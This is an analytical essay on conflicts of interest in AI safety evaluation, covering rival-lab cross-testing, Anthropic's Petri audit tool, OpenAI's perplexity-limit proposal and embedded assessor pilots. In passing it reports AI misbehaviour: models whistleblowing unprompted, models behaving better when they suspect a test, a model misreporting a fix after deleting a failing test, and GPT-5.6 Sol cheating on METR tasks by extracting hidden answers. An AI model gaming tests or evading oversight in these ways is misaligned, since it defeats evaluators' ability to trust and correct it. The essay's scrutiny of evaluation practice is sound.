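Neither company has announced a signed agreement since, but they are cooperating in other ways. On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Working together on safety is not the same as letting a competitor test a model and publish the results.

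### Why use a rival at all

Rivals have the skill to test each other's models and a reason to look hard, because finding a flaw may win them customers. They also bring different ideas about what to test, and a second team is most useful when it tests what the first did not. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which went beyond its usual priorities. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic making a similar argument, that there are too many ways to design these scenarios for any single research team to explore them all.

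Interest in the idea grew in 2026. In July, Musk proposed that leading developers review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months" (Ehsan). Neither man is neutral, because Musk's company would get an early look at its competitors' models, and Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic.

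### What could go wrong

A developer should not review a competitor's model before release, because it would learn what the competitor was about to launch, how good it was and how to break it. The EU's AI Act requires the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to be independent of the maker's competitors. The 2025 exercise largely avoided the problem because the models were already public. A company reviewing unreleased models could keep its reviewers apart from its product teams, but its competitor would have to trust that they stayed apart.

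The opposite danger is that rivals review each other too leniently. Suppose that a harsh report wins the reviewer $5 million of its rival's business, and that the rival retaliates with an equally harsh report in every later round. In a one-off exercise, the harsh reviewer keeps its $5 million. If each round has an 80% chance of leading to another, the reviewer can expect four more rounds and $20 million in losses, so it does better to be lenient. These figures are invented, but the same incentive could make reports under a permanent agreement softer than those from the 2025 pilot. If Google joined, OpenAI could test Anthropic, Anthropic could test Google, and Google could test OpenAI. No company would then review its own reviewer, although all three could still agree to be lenient.

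Leniency between the largest developers could also hurt smaller ones. Ehsan warns that two dominant companies might certify each other, which would raise the cost of entering the market without making models much safer. Newcomers could have to meet a standard based on the two companies' in-house tests, even if they had no say in those tests and no comparable staff to test anyone in return. Publishing the tests would help a little. Anthropic released materials from the exercise, and later Petri, a free tool that automates this kind of audit.

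Competition law is a smaller obstacle to testing than to some of the other plans under discussion. A company that tests a rival's public model and publishes the result does not restrict anyone's sales. Sharing launch dates or agreeing with competitors to hold back models would be riskier. Three days before Lehane spoke, Dario Amodei had called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk soon supported him. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption from competition law to coordinate on safety. A regulator might disagree if that coordination turned into an agreement about when to release products.

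A public body could draw on the rivals' skill while giving them less control over the testing. OpenAI suggested that government institutes such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute could help standardise the equipment for cross-testing. Such an institute could go further by collecting tests from every developer, running them all on every model and publishing the scores without asking the developers' permission. A company could still contribute tests that its own model passed easily, but its rivals would contribute tests too.

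## Developers' own tests and principles as industry standards

A developer's test can become an industry standard without any law requiring it. Suppose a developer writes a test for deception and releases it for free. Rivals and government institutes use it because writing their own would take months. A bank's purchasing department notices scores from the test in several companies' reports and starts asking every supplier for one. A regulator that needs to define adequate testing then cites the test because it is already widely used.

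A developer that releases a free safety test gains little at first, because anyone can ignore it. The developer gains influence when others adopt the test, since it chose which behaviours to measure and what counts as a bad result. The test also becomes harder to replace, because nobody can compare scores on a new one with years of old results. Once buyers ask for the score, the developer can affect its rivals' sales, and if a regulator cites the test, the developer has some say in who may sell a model at all. If the developer still maintains the test at that point, a routine software update could change what the law requires.

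A developer that writes a safety test also has a head start, because it can run the test on its own models and fix them before anyone else has seen the test.

### Petri and Bloom

In October 2025 Anthropic launched Petri, its free tool for automating the kind of audit it had carried out on OpenAI's models.

A researcher describes a situation in plain language. For example, the model being tested might work for an invented company that asks it to summarise documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden in the files. Another AI model, the auditor, plays the user, invents the files and tools, and makes up what the tools return. It can also rewind the conversation to try another approach. A separate model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on behaviours such as deception and sycophancy. People can then read the most worrying transcripts.

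For the first published ranking, Anthropic ran 111 of these scenarios on 14 models. Average scores for overall misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 (lower is better). Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the worst. Older Claude models did less well, and Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions.

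When a test ranks its developer's newest model first, the test may be biased or the model may be good. Anthropic had used similar automated auditors when it assessed Sonnet 4.5, so it had a chance to find and fix the faults that Petri looks for. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic disclosed this tendency and called the ranking "very provisional".

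The choice of what to count as misbehaviour can matter more than the scores. In some of Petri's scenarios, models reported their fictional employers to outsiders without being told to. A few did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic considers such reporting generally inappropriate for current models, because they often misunderstand what they see and could leak private information. Someone who wanted AI systems to expose crimes might score the same behaviour as good. Anthropic's judgement counted against its own product, because Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest whistleblowing score of the seven models compared, and GPT-5 had the lowest.

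Organizations outside Anthropic have adopted Petri. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of how it checks whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so a company that wants to compare its model with Claude has a reason to use it too.

Anthropic then handed control of Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any AI developer, so that people across the industry would trust its results. Two months earlier, Promptfoo had moved in the opposite direction, from an independent company to OpenAI.

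The handover addresses the most serious form of standard-setting power, the ability to change a test after others have come to rely on it. Anthropic's earlier choices about which behaviours to measure remain, although Meridian and its users can revise them. The handover protects Petri only as long as Meridian is independent enough to disagree with Anthropic.

Petri's third version, released at the time of the handover, lets users adjust the auditor separately from the model under test. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use, so the model is less likely to detect the test. The new version also works with Bloom, another free Anthropic tool. Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour, while Bloom examines one in depth. For example, researchers who found through Petri that a model sometimes flattered users could study the flattery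 with Bloom. Users choose the behaviour that Bloom examines, so Anthropic has less control over what is tested than it does with Petri.

### Guidance written by the companies under review

Developers have published their own guidance on what outside assessors may see, when they test a model and what the public will learn, all of which must be decided before testing begins.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessment covers the confirmatory and robustness assessments described earlier, plus a third kind that the Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its own tests. For example, a biologist might design a test of whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. This work is useful, but it is closer to consulting than to review. If the biologist's firm later confirmed the test's result, it would be reviewing its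 own work.

The Forum's members engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developer chooses the times and depths. This is often sensible, since testing a half-trained model may reveal little, but it also gives a developer a respectable reason to invite assessors late or show them only a small part of its work.

Other parts of the report are stricter. The Forum suggests that assessors repeat the tests whose results fall close to a danger threshold, which are the tests most likely to delay a launch. It also warns reviewers about developers who pick data that supports their case or treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A group that only wanted to protect its members would probably have left this advice out.

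The Forum describes the report as an account of members' practices "rather than prescribed standards", and points out that no such standards exist yet. That absence could give the report more influence than the Forum claims for it. For example, an insurer deciding whether a developer's outside checks were adequate may compare them with the leading developers' normal practices, relying on a report those developers wrote themselves.

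OpenAI published more detailed guidance on September 22, 2026, with four areas to assess and seven principles for the work. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the guidance is based on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the developer is managing the risks adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the risks that remain.

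OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence supports the safety case, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting round restrictions. It also wants them to check safeguards against misuse, such as filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, and it wants authorised tests of how AI agents behave when they meet access controls and other barriers in realistic conditions. A developer that let outsiders examine its training methods would be showing them more than most customers see.

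The developer still writes the claims that assessors check. If it claims that its model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon, an assessor might confirm this without learning whether the model could help a trained biologist. OpenAI says that assessors should have enough access to find risks it has missed. That would address the problem if assessors have the time and money to look beyond the claim.

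Under the principles, developers get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Software companies have long had a similar arrangement with people who find security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But the arrangement can also improve the developer's record. For example, an assessor might get dangerous hacking help from a model in 40 of 100 attempts, then in only 2 of 100 after the developer repairs the filter. Buyers could learn from the second result alone that the model is now safer, but they would need both results to learn that the developer's own tests had missed, or tolerated, a serious weakness. A fixed deadline would also help, since a developer could otherwise delay publication by never finishing the repair.

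Developers may also ask for redactions. A request that the assessor can refuse would be better than the right of approval in OpenAI's contracts, but assessors who want more work from a developer will not refuse often.

A week before OpenAI published its definitions, Sam Altman argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, as Constantin noted. If Congress adopted that idea without carefully defining "safety case", regulators might borrow OpenAI's definition.

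### A measure for limiting AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a standard measure that could determine when developers must stop making their models more capable. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety rules. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

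Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Suppose the text has three words, and the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words that actually came next. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

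perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*) = 2^*L*,

where *L* is the loss, the average of −log₂ *p*. The first model has a loss of 2 and the second a loss of 1.

Researchers usually report the loss, and OpenAI did so too. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. (Perplexity itself cannot fall below 1.)

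A model's perplexity depends on how it divides up text. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that changing a model's vocabulary is enough to change its perplexity. Suppose one model treats "unsafe" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into "un" and "safe" and gives each part a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 16 and the second has 4. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

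Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and welcomed shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as the limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

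Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
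| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three Claude Sonnet models with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes two other objections from Kaplan. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

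Outsiders had raised similar problems. Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws were relying on pretraining just as companies turned to other methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave an extreme example of cheating in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z. One such word would make its perplexity infinite, so by that measure it would be the weakest model ever made. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

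### Whom the limit would favour

OpenAI's past results suggest one way a limit on loss could suit it. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of its progress in that time came from later stages of training, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed it.

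OpenAI's position has since changed. Its pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, and an unreleased model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2. A limit between those two losses would make OpenAI hold back its best model while weaker rivals caught up, whereas a limit just beyond the unreleased model would let OpenAI release it and keep rivals from going much further. Where the limit is set therefore matters more to OpenAI than which measure is used. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

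A limit on pretraining, wherever it was set, would also favour companies that are good at reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it. A smaller developer that reached the limit without comparable resources would find it harder to keep improving its models.

Kaplan has interests too. According to Faisal, Anthropic used less computing power for most of its 2026 models than outsiders had assumed. A limit on computing power would constrain such an efficient company less than a limit on loss, which applies however little computing power a developer uses to reach it. Kaplan also relied on Anthropic's own version of the capability index. But his alternative would restrict Anthropic as well. It would track a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors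 working inside the companies would verify the figures. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Lorica, who works for neither company, similarly wants more attention to monitoring and to the share of development work that AI does.

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell which of them a given limit would stop first. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test data. They support the proposal, despite its weaknesses, if a reasonable outsider judges compliance.

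Pachocki's openness about the proposal's drawbacks makes it less likely that it was mainly a commercial move. He acknowledged that publishing the losses would reveal to competitors where OpenAI stood. He also listed several weaknesses of the measure, including that it is hard to compare across companies and does not account for later training.

### The defence of developers' tests

Developers can fairly say that they supplied tests when few others could. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Petri lets a researcher try out a new idea about a model's behaviour with a few minutes of work, instead of having to build the scenario, run the model and read every transcript. Employees of METR, an independent evaluation group, welcomed OpenAI's loss measurements, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, called perplexity a natural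 measure to track and set limits around.

An open test is also easier to correct than a secret one. Anyone who thinks Petri is too hard on whistleblowing can change the scoring and publish a different ranking. A developer that hid a bias in its public code would risk embarrassment if someone found it. This defence is strongest for Petri and weakest for the loss figures, because outsiders don't have the models or text used to produce those figures. Even with an open test, someone has to pay for the checking, and the people best qualified to do it often work for other developers.

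### Evidence that a test favours its author

The best evidence that a developer's test favours its own models is that their lead shrinks on other organisations' tests. Suppose Claude beats GPT by six points on Anthropic's test, but by only one point on tests of the same behaviour from Google and a government institute. The five-point difference would suggest that Anthropic's test favours Claude, especially if later models showed the same pattern. The bias might be unintentional, but a buyer who relied on Anthropic's test would still overrate Claude.

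An outsider could check whether a company had trained its model to pass a test by writing 100 new scenarios that cover the same behaviours as the published ones. If Claude misbehaved in 5% of the published scenarios and 15% of the new ones, while GPT's rate stayed at 10%, Claude's better behaviour would be partly specific to the published scenarios. Researchers could also use a different model as the judge, because models tend to favour their own output. They could run old models through each new version of a test to see whose scores the changes improved.

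Guidance on outside assessment needs a different check. Assessors could publish how many redactions each developer requested and why, and how many days passed between each finding and its publication. If most redactions concerned failed safeguards rather than trade secrets, the developer would be using the redaction rule to protect its reputation.

Before anyone agreed on a loss limit, a third party could score every company's models on the same secret text and publish which models each possible limit would stop. Everyone could then see if OpenAI or Anthropic argued for a limit that would stop its rival's next model but not its own.

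## Evaluators part-owned by a rival developer: Scale AI and Goodfire

A company that tests AI models may be part-owned by one of the developers whose models it tests. In June 2025 Meta, the developer of the Llama models, bought 49% of Scale AI, which sold training data and evaluations to several of Meta's rivals. Two months earlier Anthropic had invested in Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models and has since agreed to embed researchers at OpenAI.

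OpenAI owns Promptfoo outright, so it can decide what Promptfoo's staff do. A part-owner may have a lot of influence or almost none, depending on terms that companies rarely publish.

### Meta and Scale AI

Scale mainly sold training data. Developers paid it to find people who could label images, write good answers to difficult questions, or say which of two answers was better. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI were customers.

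Scale also sold evaluations. Its testers tried to make customers' models fail and scored the answers, and its research lab ran public rankings called the SEAL leaderboards. Scale kept many of the leaderboard questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them. Scale and the non-profit Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Developers often quote their models' scores on it when they launch a model.

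Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's new AI lab but stayed on Scale's board. Meta's shares carried no voting rights, and Scale said Meta would not see other customers' confidential information.

Within days of Meta's deal with Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, and Scale's revenue in 2024 was about $870 million. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back, according to the same report. OpenAI ended its work with Scale too, but it had started to cut back months before the deal, so the deal was probably not its main reason.

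Meta's rivals feared that Meta would learn their research plans, which orders for training data can reveal. If Google asked Scale for 50,000 worked answers about tax law, for example, Meta could guess that Google was building a tax product. Customers also gave Scale's workers early versions of their products. Meta's lack of votes did little to reassure them, because a shareholder can learn confidential information without voting rights, and Wang probably knew some of it already.

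These customers left quickly, which suggests that they were not locked in. Several other companies, such as Surge AI and Mercor, sold similar data. In July 2025 Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its staff, although its new chief executive mainly blamed earlier over-expansion.

Scale's public rankings survived because Scale does not need a developer's permission to test a model that is already on sale. Google could stop buying data from Scale but could not take Gemini off its leaderboards. Scale therefore kept some power to set standards for companies that no longer trusted it with their secrets. In September 2025 it published SWE-Bench Pro, a test of how well models repair and extend real software. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had the top scores. This is weak evidence that Scale did not slant its tests towards Meta, its new shareholder, because Meta had no coding model that could plausibly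 have come first.

Private testing depends much more on trust, because a developer has to choose to share its unreleased model. Meta's competitors have good reason to share theirs with an evaluator other than Scale. How much private testing Scale still does for them is not public.

Meta's stake also made Scale's secret questions a possible source of bias. If Meta obtained the questions, it could train its models on them, and its scores would rise even if Scale graded every answer honestly. An outsider could check for this by testing the models on newly written questions, the same check that works for a developer's own test.

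### What Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. If a model reports that it fixed a bug when it actually deleted the failing test, someone who reads only the report may be fooled, but an interpretability researcher might find internal activity that usually appears when the model is deceiving someone. Such evidence would be especially valuable in a safety review when the model suspects it is being tested. However, finding it requires access to the model's internals, which developers guard closely.

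Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025 (Bak-Coleman, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand how its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way, the blogger Mowshowitz relayed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good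 Evaluators* (2026).

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four embedded assessors, outside researchers who work within a developer's offices and systems. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI said its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make OpenAI's models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

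Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and the Frontier Model Forum would probably class this help as supplementation. It is not an independent assessment of OpenAI's models. There is nothing wrong with such help, though, and fixing a fault during training may do more for safety than publishing a critical report afterwards.

OpenAI also gets to study at length a company it considered buying. Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI might make another offer, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

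Anthropic is one of those owners, if it still holds its shares, and its interests conflict. If it owned 2% of Goodfire (an invented figure), a $5 billion sale to OpenAI would have brought it $100 million. As a shareholder, Anthropic would want Goodfire to keep OpenAI happy, but as a competitor it might prefer Goodfire to publish something damaging about OpenAI's models. Neither interest matters much unless Anthropic can influence what Goodfire writes.

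Anthropic might also learn something about how OpenAI trains its models, even if nobody leaked a document. Suppose Goodfire's researchers discovered while studying OpenAI's models that a certain internal signal predicts cheating. They could look for the same signal in every model they studied afterwards, including Anthropic's if it became a customer. It would be hard to say whether they were using OpenAI's secret or their own expertise.

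How serious this is depends on facts that are not public, including whether Anthropic still has its stake in Goodfire, how large the stake is, whether it comes with a board seat, and whether Anthropic has a right to see Goodfire's accounts or plans. Investors in young companies often negotiate such rights. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

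Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was public long before OpenAI chose the company, so OpenAI presumably considered the risk acceptable. Google judged differently with Scale, but Meta had bought nearly half of Scale and hired its founder. OpenAI can also use a contract to protect its secrets, while readers of Goodfire's findings have no contract and must rely on whatever Goodfire and OpenAI disclose.

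### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

Altman promised on September 12, 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced a pilot, which it presented as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House accord. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable term |
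|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer's control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, without pay |

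Access varies with the task and can include source code, training data, copies of a model saved during training, and conversations with the researchers responsible. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read their raw written reasoning. It may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal could at least embarrass OpenAI.

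Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a model might not come forward on those terms.

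OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but it does not explain why Altman promised more.

Apollo has since complained too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo is a more persuasive critic than most because it has something to lose by annoying OpenAI. Its complaint also suggests that OpenAI has not captured it.

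A narrow scope matters most when an assessor finds nothing. Suppose one of a model's ten training stages taught it to hide its mistakes, and each stage is equally likely to be the one. A perfect examination of a single stage would find the problem only one time in ten. A clean report on that stage would be accurate, but readers would learn very little about the model from it.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. Transluce therefore has no fee to lose by being critical, but it can still lose access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the terms, so Transluce may be negotiating with OpenAI while it writes up what OpenAI did wrong.

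Apollo has a mild self-review problem. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. That experience will help Apollo know where to look for problems. But if one of those methods failed, Apollo would have to report that its own earlier tests had missed something.

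Each member of Transluce's embedded team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as for security. OpenAI needs a check like this before it shows outsiders its models, but the same check would let it reject a known critic.

OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally keeps someone who has done a sensitive job from taking certain other jobs for a while. Barring an assessor from moving to Anthropic protects OpenAI's secrets, while barring a move to OpenAI protects the public, because someone who hopes to work there has a reason to write a favorable report. A pilot could have either rule without the other. Neither would remove a conflict that comes from ownership, since a Goodfire researcher could wait a year before joining Anthropic while Anthropic still owned part of Goodfire.

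### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private talks, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

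The companies' main worry about trade secrets was that evaluators working inside their offices might take what they learned to a rival. The talks covered having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A company has even more reason to worry if a competitor owns shares in its evaluator.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) recounted that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on from that demand. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms that are new to the work need Anthropic's approval to publish until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto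 over entire reports. Its normal practice is to take out confidential details, and an evaluator is free to mention any large cuts.

Anthropic's distinction makes sense for protecting secrets, because a new firm is more likely to reveal one by accident. But a new firm also has less of a reputation and more to gain from a second contract, so it is less likely to object if Anthropic cuts too much.

Secrets and safety findings can be hard to separate. Suppose an assessor finds that a model learned to deceive because its training rewarded answers that a particular automatic grader scored highly. The grader's design may be a valuable secret, and it is also the cause of the problem. If the developer removes that detail from the report, readers learn that training "may encourage deception" but cannot judge how serious the fault is or whether the developer has fixed it.

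When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential information. It also said it changed no conclusions or takeaways because of the review. But METR warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

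METR reported that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. One of METR's main measurements is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The cheating made this measurement almost useless, because the result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. OpenAI approved the publication of these findings, which suggests that it did not use its power of approval to hide bad news. Readers still cannot tell how it would have treated a worse finding just before an important launch.

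The pilot's terms give OpenAI less power over publication than it had over that report. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the cuts affect Transluce's conclusions, Transluce can say so. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. The committee will also receive the uncut findings.

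Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This keeps competitors from learning what OpenAI will launch next, but it also hides from the public any danger in the newest models, which may already be doing research inside the company. The committee would still hear about such a danger.

Apollo's contract has a different restriction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as the system's records, before publishing that. The rule guards against publishing a mistaken remark as fact. If OpenAI refused to confirm the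 remark, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

OpenAI's assessment principles, published in September, already allowed redactions and time to fix problems before publication. The newer terms are more useful to readers because they let assessors describe how the restrictions limited them.

### What AEF-1 says about a competitor's control

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published conditions for independent evaluation, called AEF-1. It includes a checklist where evaluators record how far they met the conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its terms at OpenAI.

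Three of the conditions bear on ownership and competitors:

- Section 2.2 covers control: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider here is the company whose model is under review.
- Section 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose any equity stake that a competitor of that company holds in it.
- Section 2.4(5) covers staff who, during the evaluation, also work for the provider or its direct competitors.

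Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 therefore requires disclosure of a competitor's stake without expressly barring a competitor's control. The wording supports this. Promptfoo could meet section 2.2 when it tests Claude, even though OpenAI owns all of Promptfoo, because the provider would be Anthropic, which does not control Promptfoo. Scale could meet it when it tests GPT, whatever power Meta had over Scale. Each firm would still have to disclose its owner.

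The gap is understandable, since the most familiar danger is a company controlling its own reviewer. The forum considered competitors when it wrote the conditions on equity and staff, so adding competitors to section 2.2 would be a small change.

Disclosure still lets a reader who knows that Meta owns 49% of Scale look for a second opinion before relying on Scale's ranking of GPT, but the reader would find it harder to correct the ranking. If Scale gave GPT 70 points out of 100, the reader would not know whether a neutral evaluator would have given it 70, 72 or 80. Disclosing the size of Anthropic's stake in Goodfire also would not show whether Anthropic could see Goodfire's plans.

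Bak-Coleman also criticises the staff condition because it covers only simultaneous employment. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, so the example is less damaging than it sounds. AEF-1 also has a general condition that evaluators clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which should cover job talks, although a specific question would be harder to overlook.

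After an earlier post about forum members' ties to the AI industry, people involved in the forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1. The criticism of AEF-1 itself appeared on December 3, 2026, and the forum is not known to have answered it.

AI evaluation could borrow a rule from medicine to cover ties to competitors. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they count ties to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could keep helping OpenAI's researchers, while evaluators not part-owned by an OpenAI competitor would draw the public conclusions about whether OpenAI's models were safe.

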